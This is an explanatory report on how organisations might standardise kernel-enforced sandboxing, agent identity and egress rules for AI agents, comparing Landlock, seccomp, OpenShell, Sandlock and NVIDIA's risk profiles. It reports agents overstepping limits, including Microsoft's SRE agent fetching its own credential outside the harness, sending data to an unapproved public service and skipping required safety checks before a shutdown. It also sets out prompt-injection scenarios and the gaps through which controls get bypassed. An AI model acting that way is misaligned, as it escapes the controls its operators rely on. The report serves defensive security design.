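# Standardising kernel-level controls, identity and egress rules for AI agents across organisations

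## Kernel-level controls, agent identity and egress rules explained

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using connected tools. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run computer systems. To do this work, agents execute commands, use credentials and contact other organisations' machines. Kernel-level controls are limits that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces on a program whether or not the program is written to respect them. An agent identity is an identifier and credential belonging to the agent, separate from its user's. Egress rules govern which outside destinations a program may contact and what it may request there. Security engineers disagree about whether organisations can settle on a common set of these controls, and about what a standard should address first.

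A single routine task can involve kernel-level controls, agent identity and egress rules. For example, company A asks its coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent reads A's source code, downloads packages from a public registry, edits some files, reruns the test and pushes a branch (a separate line of changes awaiting review) to A's code host. Part of the fault is in a component A buys from supplier B, so the agent also opens a ticket in B's support system. A controls the machine the agent runs on but not the registry, and B has to decide whether to accept a ticket from a program it knows nothing about.

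### From model output to system call

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns a request into action. Software called the harness runs this loop. When it receives the request to repair the test, the harness combines the session history, any stored notes and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model as a list of messages. The model returns text. If that text is a tool call, with a tool's name and arguments, the harness parses it and runs the tool. It then adds the tool's output to the list and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

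The model's text has no effect outside the conversation until the harness parses it. Suppose the text contains a call to the shell tool to run A's tests. The harness starts a process, a running program with its own memory and the rights of a user account. A process cannot read a disk or send data over a network by itself. It must make a separate request to the kernel, known as a system call, for each operation, such as opening a source file, starting a helper program or connecting to the registry. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes the operating system's role here as authorising requests from subjects, such as processes, to perform operations on objects, such as files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections).

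By default, the process has the rights of the employee who started the agent. The kernel can identify the account, file path and network address, but it has no information about the failing test or which sentence in the conversation led to the command.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in deployed agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found 11 present with equivalent protection and 65 missing altogether, most of them protections such as privilege separation and tamper-proof audit. Ring 0 is the most privileged mode of a processor. A coding agent runs as an ordinary program, but it has no separate privilege levels inside it, so whatever the model outputs carries the user's full authority. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they also found that access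 checks were in individual tools and not in the process. A rule attached to the file tool therefore did not cover the same write made through the shell. The experiments tested whether a boundary existed, not how often an attacker would cross it. A sandbox around the whole agent can still limit what it reaches.

### Why a prompt cannot guarantee a limit

Company A could write its limits into the prompt, telling the agent to leave the production passwords alone and to contact only the registry and the code host. The model will usually comply, but it receives the prompt in the same stream as everything else the agent reads, including the documentation of a stranger's package. Text in that material can redirect the agent's behaviour, which is called prompt injection.

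*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the common comparison between the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, the older attack, someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the input as data whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges, and recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

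*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that process instructions and data through one shared representation without enforced separation. The origin of a piece of text cannot be reliably recovered from that representation, and untrusted text takes part in the computation that steers the output. Finite training cannot cover the endless rewordings of an instruction. The proof would not apply to a model built with separate channels, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidate designs, such as typed regions of the context and data blocks that cannot act as instructions. In present systems, according to the survey, delimiters and warnings are useful but do not form a hard boundary. Even full separation would leave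 a gap, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, because hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the model follows no foreign instruction. For example, a false version number in a package's documentation would be enough to make A's agent download the wrong version.

Attacks on recent models usually fail in tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results for Claude Opus 5, the model described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5 per cent for the preceding model, and they failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on a similar external benchmark. These are large gains, but each rate was measured on one model version against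 one collection of attacks. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, finding no successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent. Supplier B cannot treat such a number as a limit on what A's agent will do, particularly if A changes models next month.

Limits in a prompt can also fail without an attacker. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents operating beyond their intended boundaries in the summer of 2026, during long runs with reduced model safeguards. NVIDIA distinguishes behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries, from infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. The harness is a behavioural control, partly because its users can reprogram it.

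### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that does not depend on a program's good behaviour is more than fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this. The panel worried most about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

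Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for someone to assure that its analysis and tests are complete. In a companion volume with the fuller reasoning, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) adds that the second requirement covers the operating system's own code, and equates the third with being capable of proof.

The panel's worked example, the Honeywell 635 computer, shows how demanding this is. Its hardware confined each user's program to a separate area of memory, but its operating system, GCOS III, switched that check off while doing work on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to verify. The panel wanted to gather the security functions into a much smaller piece of software,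 which it named the security kernel.

Li and colleagues observe that rules in a prompt meet none of the three requirements. Later text can override them, nothing forces the model to consult them, and nobody can test a large language model exhaustively. An operating system kernel does much better on the first two requirements, because every file, process and connection that A's agent uses on its own machine already passes through it. The kernel-first argument is based on this advantage. Kernels do poorly on the third requirement, though, because the general-purpose kernels in use today are far larger than the system that Anderson's panel rejected for its size.

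The 1972 panel could assume a list of permissions drawn up beforehand, but that assumption is harder to make for agents. According to *Kairos*, a 2026 design for a monitor at the system boundary, whether an agent's action is permitted often depends on where a piece of data came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions must then err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. *Kairos* instead holds an action's effects in a staging area and releases or suppresses them later.

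### Two meanings of "kernel"

Kernel-first is the position that a standard for agents should begin with limits that the operating system kernel enforces. *Make Trust Irrelevant* (DesoPK, 2026), an essay on GitHub, calls for "hard, kernel-enforced limits on authority", which should hold whether the agent is aligned, confused or malicious.

Other authors use "kernel" to mean a small trusted policy core inside or beside the agent's software. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents a policy engine that intercepts an agent's actions and invites readers to think of it as "the kernel for AI agents". In the sample code in a follow-up post, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), an object named StatelessKernel receives a proposed action, such as deleting a user's record. Before any system call takes place, it checks the action against policies that forbid writing,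 allow at most 100 calls a minute and require two human approvals for any deletion. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the toolkit's description of itself as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation", and objects that the engine and the agent share one process, so neither is protected from the other. mosiddi also describes running the engine in a neighbouring container, which separates it further from the agent but does not make it an operating system kernel.

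Some designs combine the two. Zou and colleagues propose a policy layer that follows delegation, memory and tool use, and ties each permitted action to checks on the resulting system calls. *Governed MCP* (2026) moves the check on tool calls into an operating system kernel and appeals to Anderson's three properties for it. The paper counts 59 paths through the system, of which the gate covers 43, and discloses that six system-call paths are still open, so whether a check is "always invoked" has to be measured. In a common baseline, the distinction between kernel and tool-call controls would determine what an auditor inspects. "Kernel-first" means that the operating system enforces the rules, while Microsoft's engine enforces them at the tool call.

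### What each control does and misses

With kernel-level controls, Company A can confine the agent's process to the project's directory, keep it away from stored passwords and stop it from starting programs outside an approved set. Linux mechanisms for this include Landlock, seccomp and namespaces. A well-built restriction also applies to every further process that the tools start. However, these controls cannot interpret the meaning of what the agent reads or writes. Zou and colleagues give examples of events that look normal at the level of system calls: an injected instruction arriving as well-formed data from a tool, a permitted write of content that came from a poisoned memory, and an agent passing another agent more authority than it should. A's kernel controls also do not apply to B's machines, and B cannot tell from a ticket it receives over the network how A configured its systems.

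An agent identity lets B see who is making a request. If the agent borrows an engineer's password, B's records attribute its requests to the engineer. If it has its own credential, B can see that the request comes from A's coding agent, acting for a particular engineer, with authority only to open tickets. Passing on limited authority in this way is called delegation, and it should only ever narrow that authority. In the toolkit that mosiddi describes, an agent that can read and write may give a second agent permission to read, but never more than it holds itself. Existing schemes such as SPIFFE and OAuth supply parts of this. But an identity does not confine the agent on A's own machine, and its credential remains valid after injected text has redirected the agent. If the agent can read the raw credential, other software may end up using it too, which is why NVIDIA recommends keeping it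 out of the agent's reach.

Egress rules cover the connections in between. A might allow connections to the registry, the code host and B's support system, and block all others, a policy known as default deny. A network gateway can apply it. NVIDIA warns that data can still leave through an allowed service, and A's source code could be included in an otherwise legitimate support ticket. Egress rules also can't stop the agent from deleting local files. They depend on the other two controls, because the gateway needs an agent's identity to apply the right rules, and the kernel or an equivalent barrier must prevent processes from bypassing the gateway to reach the network.

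### What counts as a standard

People use "standard" for different kinds of agreement. A protocol fixes the messages that two systems exchange. For example, agents call external tools through the Model Context Protocol, which would let A's agent communicate with B's ticket service without requiring either company to restrict anything. A shared interface fixes how components fit together within a system. Microsoft offers its Agent Control Specification as such an interface. It is a portable description of how an agent's software should consult and enforce policies, and two companies could adopt it but set opposite rules.

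A configuration baseline specifies the limits more directly. It prescribes settings for a particular product, as the CIS Benchmarks do for operating systems, so that anyone can compare a machine with the list. Because the settings are so specific, each baseline is tied to a platform and a version. A control catalogue is more general. NIST SP 800-53, from the US standards institute, describes safeguards such as access control and audit logging, and each organisation selects from them and adapts them to its systems. Under a certification scheme, an outside assessor examines an organisation against stated requirements and issues a result that others can rely on. If B asks for A's certificate, how useful the certificate is depends on which of the other documents the assessor tested against and how much of A's system the examination covered.

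Supporters of a kernel-first standard would begin with a minimum set of limits that the operating system enforces wherever an agent runs. Those who favour standardising outcomes would specify what security must achieve at each level of risk and let each organisation choose the mechanism. Supporters of an identity-first standard would start from supplier B's ability to check for itself which agent is making a request, for whom and with what delegated authority. Advocates of control at the tool call would put the main check there because software can still recognise the proposed action, such as opening a ticket or deleting a record, before it is broken down into system calls.

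## The case for a common baseline enforced by the operating system

Red Hat, which sells an enterprise version of Linux, argues for kernel-enforced limits on audit grounds. It says that banks and telecoms operators that put agents into production have to prove that an agent could not have reached a particular resource, and that showing it probably did not is no use to them. A filter based on machine learning can only offer a probability, whereas the kernel either permits a request or refuses it. The kernel makes the same decision on a given request whether the model is doing what its user wanted, has misread a document or is acting on injected text. A rule that closes a directory also still holds when Company A changes models, unlike the result of a prompt-injection test.

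On this view, a common baseline looks feasible because Linux already contains the mechanisms, and organisations would only have to agree on settings. Red Hat is building on OpenShell, an open-source program that starts agents inside a sandbox. Open Source For You points out that OpenShell relies on existing kernel isolation mechanisms and adds no new ones. Red Hat ships OpenShell as a developer preview and names NVIDIA, Docker, GitHub, SAP, Google and Dell as fellow backers. It reports that customers also want the central IT department to set a minimum that teams can build on but not weaken. A standard would apply such a minimum across many companies.

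Red Hat, which sells products based on this idea, treats kernel isolation as only the lowest of five layers. The four above it are network policy, content checks, adversarial testing and signed software images.

### What each Linux mechanism can enforce

Landlock lets a process give up access to files it could otherwise use. The process first creates a ruleset naming the kinds of access to restrict, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then adds rules, each permitting some of those kinds of access to a directory and everything beneath it. Once the process applies the ruleset to itself, the kernel refuses any access of a named kind that no rule permits. The process can tighten the restriction but never remove it, and every program it starts inherits it. None of this requires administrator rights.

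Landlock's coverage depends on the kernel version. It began with file rules and later added rules for TCP ports. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that Linux 6.12 and later also support limits on signals and some local sockets. The *Landlock* page in the current Linux kernel documentation also lists permissions for using namespaces and capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides administrator rights. The kernel documentation for version 7.0 lists network rights for TCP only, while that for version 7.2 adds UDP, the protocol that carries most name lookups. In all these versions, the network rules specify ports, not machines. If Company A permits port 443 for encrypted web traffic, the rule allows connections to the package registry, the code host and almost every other website.

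Seccomp restricts system calls through a filter, a small program that the process installs and the kernel runs at the start of each call. The filter receives the call's identifying number and the processor register values that hold its arguments. It can allow the call, make it fail, end the process or pass the decision to a supervising program. The filter can check arguments that are plain numbers. For example, the call that creates a socket takes a number for the type of network, and OpenShell allows only four types.

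When a program opens a file, however, the register holds only a pointer to the place in memory where the program stored the path, and a filter can't follow pointers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* page explains that this restriction prevents a race between checking and use, in which another thread could change the path after the filter had read it but before the kernel acted on it. The same page warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Because it can't follow pointers, a seccomp filter can stop a process from opening files or making connections altogether, but it can't block only the file that holds the passwords or only connections to a particular address.

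Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. In a separate mount namespace, a process has its own arrangement of file systems and no path to a directory that nobody mounted there. In a process namespace, it can list only the processes in its own group. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside until someone adds one. A user namespace lets a process appear as the administrator inside the sandbox while the host treats it as an ordinary account. This limits the damage if the process escapes the sandbox, though OpenShell leaves user namespaces off by default on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

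Control groups let the kernel track how much memory and processor time a group of processes uses, and how many processes it contains, and enforce a limit on each. If A's faulty test keeps starting new processes, it reaches the limit before it exhausts the machine. Control groups do not restrict which files or machines the group may use.

BPF programs are the most flexible of the five mechanisms. An administrator loads a small program into the kernel, which checks that it is safe to run. The administrator then attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel's code such as the start of a system call. At a tracing hook, the program can observe and record operations. To refuse an operation, it must be attached to a hook whose result the kernel obeys, such as those of the Linux Security Modules framework, which Landlock also uses. Wang and Zheng point out that loading a BPF program of this kind generally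 requires administrator rights, which developers often lack on their own machines.

### How OpenShell combines the mechanisms

NVIDIA's *Architecture* page for OpenShell describes two separate parts. The agent runs inside a sandbox with a small runtime that launches it and reports its requests. A supervisor outside the sandbox holds the policy and decides whether to allow network access. Because the runtime shares the sandbox with the agent, it holds no provider credentials and makes no policy decisions.

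NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the order in which OpenShell applies its controls:

1. The software that creates the sandbox sets up its outer boundary, including a block on direct network access, and assigns an account without administrator rights.
2. The runtime checks that it has no capabilities, that it cannot gain new privileges and that the kernel supports the required features.
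3. The runtime installs a first seccomp filter, which blocks operations such as mounting file systems and loading kernel modules.
4. The supervisor checks the boundary and permits the launch.
5. A new process applies Landlock to itself, followed by the remaining seccomp filters, and only then starts the agent.

All of these restrictions are in force before the harness runs its first instruction. NVIDIA contrasts this with a sandbox that the harness can call like any other tool, and argues that a control is not effective if the agent can decline to use it.

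Network requests take a longer route than file requests. When A's agent tries to download a package, seccomp stops the attempted connection and the runtime identifies the program that made it. The request then goes to the supervisor, which checks the destination against the policy. If the policy allows it, the supervisor opens the connection itself and relays the traffic. A program cannot avoid this by ignoring its proxy settings, because the sandbox has no other route to the network. If the supervisor disconnects, the runtime freezes the agent, and OpenShell ends the workload if the supervisor does not recover within a set time.

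Under an earlier edition of NVIDIA's guidance, if a kernel lacked Landlock, OpenShell by default logged a serious warning and ran the agent without file restrictions. The current edition requires the third version of Landlock's interface, introduced in Linux 6.2, for a mandatory set of file restrictions, and OpenShell refuses to start without it. Earlier versions of the interface did not control truncation, which cuts a file short. The kernel documentation still advises application developers to use whatever protection a kernel offers. That is sensible for software that strangers will install on unknown machines, since some protection is better than none. If a common baseline took the same approach, two organisations could both comply while only one of them restricted any files.

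### A policy for Company A's agent

Company A could write its file and process rules as follows, using the fields in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only:
    - /usr
    - /lib
    - /etc
  read_write:
    - /tmp
    - /dev/null
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: "1500"
  run_as_group: "1500"
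```

The agent may change files in its working directory, which holds the project, and in the temporary directory. It may read the system's programs, libraries and settings, but it cannot access any path that the policy omits. The `hard_requirement` line stops the sandbox from starting if OpenShell cannot apply one of these rules. A can change the file or process rules only by destroying the sandbox and creating another. The policy has no network section, so all outbound connections fail until A adds the registry, the code host and supplier B's support system.

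Suppose the model correctly decides to edit the failing test and calls the harness's file tool. The harness makes a system call to open the test file for writing. The seccomp filter lets the call pass because its number is not on the list of forbidden calls. The kernel then follows the path to the file and checks that the ordinary permissions allow account 1500 to write to it. Landlock looks for a rule on the directories above the file and finds the one for the working directory. The kernel opens the file, and the harness saves the edit.

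Now suppose A has mistakenly made a file of production passwords available inside the sandbox, at `/srv/production/passwords`. The documentation of a downloaded package contains an injected instruction to collect such files, and the model follows it by calling the shell tool to print the file. The shell starts a new program, which inherits the restrictions. This program makes the same kind of system call as the harness did, so the seccomp filter allows it again. But no Landlock rule allows access to `/srv` or anything beneath it, so the kernel returns "permission denied", even if the ordinary permissions would let account 1500 read the file.

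The harness adds the error message to the conversation, and the model may try again with its file tool or a Python script. The operating system applies the same check to each attempt, which removes the inconsistency that Li and colleagues found between file tools and the shell.

### How much policy the kernel can hold

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for a developer's own workstation, where an agent may start dozens of short programs a minute and the user may not have administrator rights. Sandlock makes each access decision at the earliest point where it can do so reliably. It turns decisions that can be made before a program starts into Landlock or seccomp rules, such as which directories the program may read, which TCP ports it may use and which system calls are always forbidden.

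Other decisions depend on what the program does while running, such as which machine it tries to contact, which web address it requests, what arguments it passes to another program and what file changes it makes that the user may later want to undo. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor. To handle a connection, the supervisor copies the destination out of the program's memory once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so later changes to the program's memory have no effect. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide without the risk that the data will change after it is checked, Sandlock refuses the operation.

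Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a workstation with a six-core processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial program. Running the same program under Docker, a widely used container system, took about 44 times as long in total as under Sandlock. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, it reached about 76 per cent of its unrestricted speed.

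The Redis test used Sandlock's default static rules, so it mainly shows that rules held in the kernel add almost no overhead. Decisions by the supervisor add more. Exchanging a small message with another program took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when the supervisor checked each message. This delay would be negligible for an agent that waits between a tenth of a second and ten seconds for each response from a model. The evaluation does not measure the overhead of reversible file changes, which by default also go through the supervisor. Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and refused the right operations, and all ten gave the expected result. The checks confirm that the rules work as designed, but they do not show how well Sandlock would withstand a determined attacker.

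The division of work in Sandlock shows that the kernel mechanisms available to an ordinary user can enforce only part of the policy A needs. They can block access to a directory, but they cannot restrict the agent to the registry, the code host and B's support system, because a Landlock network rule cannot distinguish between machines that use the same port. OpenShell divides the work in the same way. The kernel enforces file rules and the supervisor controls network destinations, while the kernel ensures that the agent cannot bypass the supervisor.

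A kernel-first standard would therefore have to cover the supervisor as well as the kernel's settings. In Anderson's terms, the supervisor is part of the reference monitor, so it too has to be small enough to verify. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, few enough to review carefully, but the Linux kernel underneath it is too large for that.

Sandlock also does not use control groups. Its supervisor instead estimates memory use from the amount that programs request. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for software that uses too much memory by accident, but acknowledge that control groups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine.

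### Assuming that the agent is hostile

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the case for outside enforcement further. It assumes that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism, and that "AI agents will eventually be lured to become malicious", because they constantly read unchecked material and no theory guarantees their behaviour. These assumptions are more useful as a design rule, since neither is a measurement and most agents will never behave this way. If A's controls would hold against a hostile agent, A does not need to estimate how often its agent will be confused or manipulated.

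ClawLess gives each process, file and socket a set of permissions, which vary across three levels of trust: a sandbox for downloaded scripts, the agent, and the monitor that enforces the rules. A less trusted level may never have more permissions than the level above it. One unusual permission, Visible, lets an agent refer to a credential without reading its contents. Before an agent runs, a solver (a program that checks logical formulas) tests whether the configuration satisfies the general rules. A compiler then translates the configuration into checks on system calls.

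The permissions can also depend on what the agent has already done. Under fixed rules, an agent that may both read a sensitive file and write to an outside connection can leak the file, so one of the two permissions has to go. ClawLess can leave both in place until the agent reads the file:

Read ∈ P(f, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(s, Agent))

Here P(f, Agent, t) is the set of permissions that the agent uses on the sensitive file f at time t, s is a connection to the outside, and □ means "at every later time". Once the agent has read the file, it can never again write to the connection.

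Company A would find the rule hard to apply to its main task. If A marked its private source code as sensitive, the agent would lose its outside connections as soon as it opened the project, so it could not push the repaired branch. A could use the rule more narrowly, for example to stop the agent from opening a ticket with supplier B after it has read a customer's record to reproduce a fault.

ClawLess runs the agent on gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel, and uses BPF programs to inspect the calls. ClawLess attaches these programs to a tracing hook. A program at such a hook can examine a call, but its result does not block the call, so another part of the system, presumably gVisor, has to refuse it. Lu and colleagues report no speed measurements, so it is unknown how much checking every call this way slows the system.

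Lu and colleagues assume that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws, while acknowledging that no such software or hardware exists. These two assumptions are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the threat model, because if agents can attack any mechanism, they can attack gVisor too.

### Microsoft's experience with a production agent

Microsoft came to a similar view after running an agent for a year. Its Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.) In August 2026 the company described four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

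- The agent's access to a code host expired, and it obtained a new credential without going through the harness, which was supposed to issue them.
- It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test image to a public text-recognition service.
- It came across a customer's secret in a code repository, repeated the secret in its report and stored it in memory, marked as not to be used.
- It was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. A logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe.

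Microsoft concluded that an agent will eventually do anything its environment permits, whether by accident or through manipulation, which it sums up as "The environment is the policy." Because containers share the host's kernel, its engineers moved tools and model-written code into a separate microVM for each agent and kept the harness outside. Outbound connections are now blocked by default, and software the agent can't reach adds credentials to approved requests. According to Microsoft's product documentation, each tool call also starts a new process, and the system ends that process and everything it started when the call finishes.

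These changes would have helped with two of the incidents. The agent could no longer send the image to an unapproved service, and it could no longer read the harness's files or keep a working credential. The changes would not have prevented the other two, because the agent had good reason to read the repository that contained the secret and was authorised to shut down the machine. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it. The company also requires human approval for changes to production systems while it develops an independent check that weighs the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

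Microsoft gives no incident rates from before and after the redesign, so its account cannot show how much the new environment reduced failures. Microsoft also reports that gaps keep appearing. Its engineers recently closed one where an action blocked in one tool was still available through another route.

### "Cannot be bypassed" and "not infallible"

Red Hat says that an attacker can bypass controls inside the agent's software by manipulating the agent, but that controls "at the kernel layer cannot" be bypassed this way. NVIDIA, which develops OpenShell with Red Hat, is more careful, writing that "infrastructure enforcement is not infallible." It uses "enforcement" to mean that an approved policy and a verified configuration produce the same result each time and that the agent cannot choose whether to comply, but the policy itself can still be wrong.

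Red Hat is right about manipulation by text, since no sentence in a prompt can change a Landlock rule. But one of its examples shows why NVIDIA's caution is needed. Red Hat writes that an injected instruction to read `/etc/passwd` would hit "a kernel-level wall". Landlock would in fact allow the request under OpenShell's default policy, which makes `/etc` readable according to NVIDIA's guidance, and under the policy for Company A above, which does the same. The harm would be small, since on a modern Linux system this file normally lists accounts and not passwords. But if Company A kept its production passwords elsewhere in `/etc`, and account 1500 had permission to read them, the kernel would allow access to them, applying the policy as reliably as when it blocked the file in `/srv`.

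Enforcement can also be weaker than the written policy. On Kubernetes, OpenShell relies on the cluster's network software to block direct connections, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that the software does this.

The kernel may also have flaws. Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, five of them with a severity above 9 out of 10. They count one in software of gVisor's type. Such counts partly reflect how many people look for flaws. Still, Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from what Sandlock protects against, and they recommend microVMs for customers who may attack one another on shared machines.

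Company A can therefore make only a narrower claim to an auditor than Red Hat's wording. It can say that, with this policy loaded on this kernel, the agent's processes could not open this file, assuming the kernel and supervisor work correctly. An engineer can inspect the policy and kernel version and test whether the rules are active. A success rate from a prompt-injection test gives the engineer nothing comparable to check.

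### What a common baseline would require

Assembled from these designs, a kernel-first baseline would contain roughly the following clauses:

1. The harness, its tools and every program they start run inside the restricted environment. All restrictions are in force before the agent starts.
2. The agent can open only the files and directories that the policy lists. System directories are not writable, and no listed directory contains credentials that the task does not need.
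3. The agent runs under an account without administrator rights or capabilities and cannot gain new ones.
4. The kernel refuses a published list of system calls, including those that mount file systems, load kernel modules or inspect other processes.
5. The agent has no direct network connection. All traffic goes through a supervisor outside the sandbox, which blocks every destination that the policy does not list.
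6. Control groups cap the agent's memory, processor time and number of processes.
7. The agent does not start if the kernel lacks a required feature. The organisations would have to agree on the minimum. OpenShell requires the third version of Landlock's interface, while Sandlock requires the sixth, which excludes kernels older than Linux 6.12.
8. If the supervisor fails, the agent stops until it recovers.
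9. Neither the agent nor the team using it can weaken the baseline, although a team may add restrictions.
10. The organisation states which routes to files, networks and other systems the controls cover, what they assume and what they leave out. NVIDIA already recommends this for any claim about an agent's security.

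## The case for standardising security outcomes and risk levels

A baseline built from kernel settings goes out of date quickly, because the features it relies on change between Linux versions. It also sets the same minimum for an agent that works on throwaway test data and one that changes a bank's live records. Engineers who favour standardising outcomes would instead specify what must be true, such as "the agent cannot grant itself access", and let each organisation choose the mechanism. They would set stricter requirements as the risk rises.

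### NVIDIA's design rules

NVIDIA's general advice on securing agents names no kernel feature. It draws a line through the software. The model, the harness, the tools and any stored memory are above the line, and the runtime that holds credentials and applies policy is below it. Five design rules keep security decisions below the line:

1. Components above the line propose actions and components below it decide. No model, harness, tool or memory system can give itself authority.
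2. The authoritative copy of the policy stays below the line. An agent may consult a copy when it plans, but that copy is only advice.
3. The runtime checks every effect, including file access, new processes, network requests, data operations and commands to devices.
4. Credentials and permissions are narrow, short-lived and easy to withdraw.
5. The organisation isolates each agent and can quickly revoke its access, recover from a failure and preserve the record of what happened.

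A company running Linux could satisfy the first rule with Landlock and a supervisor, and another company could use a microVM. NVIDIA adds that warning signals, such as a score for unusual behaviour, may reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. If a classifier wrongly rates Company A's agent as safe, the agent therefore gains no authority.

### Four profiles and what stays constant

NVIDIA applies these rules through four profiles, which differ in how much authority the agent has, how much damage it could do and how likely it is to behave as an adversary.

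| Profile | Typical work | Required configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated | Coding before production, with disposable data | No production credentials, a restricted network, recorded sessions |
| 2. Connected | Work before production that uses approved services | Short-lived identity, masked data, limits on request rates and spending, full logging |
| 3. Production | Changes to live systems or data | Access limited to the task, independent checks, human approval for high-impact actions |
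| 4. Adversarial | Red-team exercises, frontier models and models without guardrails | Communications blocked by default, automatic quarantine, the strongest isolation |

Four requirements apply to every profile. The agent never grants itself access, and the controls run outside its process. Every high-impact effect within the policy's scope passes a check in the system that performs the action. If a control is missing or out of date, the system moves to a safer state that the organisation approved beforehand. Anyone who makes a security claim states the paths it covers, its assumptions and its exclusions.

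The requirement for supervisor failure shows an advantage of standardising outcomes. Under the kernel-first baseline, an agent stops whenever its supervisor fails. That suits a coding agent, but an agent that stops halfway through adjusting a cooling plant may do more damage than one that finishes. NVIDIA allows controlled operation as the safer state where machinery or essential services are involved, but a rule that required every agent to stop would forbid it.

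The requirement to check an action where it happens is harder for one company to meet alone. If company A's agent could cancel an order with supplier B, B's system would perform the cancellation, so B would have to make the check.

### Company A's agent in a profile

Company A's coding agent fits the Connected profile better than the Isolated one. It resembles an Isolated workload in that it repairs tests before anything reaches customers, but A's source code is not disposable, and the agent uses a code host and B's support system. A would have to give the agent its own short-lived credential, mask customer details in any record the agent reads to reproduce a fault, cap its requests and spending, and log the whole run.

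If A then lets the agent deploy its repair to the live service, the agent moves to the Production profile. Its permission now covers one deployment of one service and ends when that deployment finishes. A separate system might rerun the tests and confirm that the code matches what a reviewer approved, and a person would have to authorise the release. The file rules in A's policy could stay unchanged, since most of the changes are to credentials, timing and approval.

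Independent checks address failures that kernel limits could not prevent, such as the premature shutdown by Microsoft's agent. Two results were missing, so a separate check on the evidence could have blocked that shutdown.

NVIDIA's table lists full logging under Connected but not under Production, and does not specify whether each profile includes the requirements of the one before. NVIDIA presumably intends the profiles to build on one another, since it calls for stronger evidence as risk rises. A standard would have to make this explicit, or a company could reduce its logging by giving an agent production access.

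### Six outcomes for a whole organisation

NVIDIA's profiles apply to agents the organisation already knows about. *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, by Familusi, Manning and colleagues, starts with finding the agents. Its baseline is for companies that have bought several security products and want to know what those products don't cover.

| Outcome | What the organisation must do | Evidence that it has succeeded |
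|---|---|---|
| Discover | Find every agent and what it depends on | An inventory that matches what monitoring observes |
| Constrain | Control which agents and components run, and what they can do | Blocked components and enforced limits |
| Authorize | Approve each agent's purpose, identity and delegated authority | An attributable identity, with authority limited by task, resource, action and time |
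| Observe | Record every important decision and action | Logs that connect the original request to its result and cost |
| Validate | Test agents, their components and what they produce | Test results for relevant threats |
| Respond | Stop and contain unsafe activity | Tested means of revoking access and quarantining agents |

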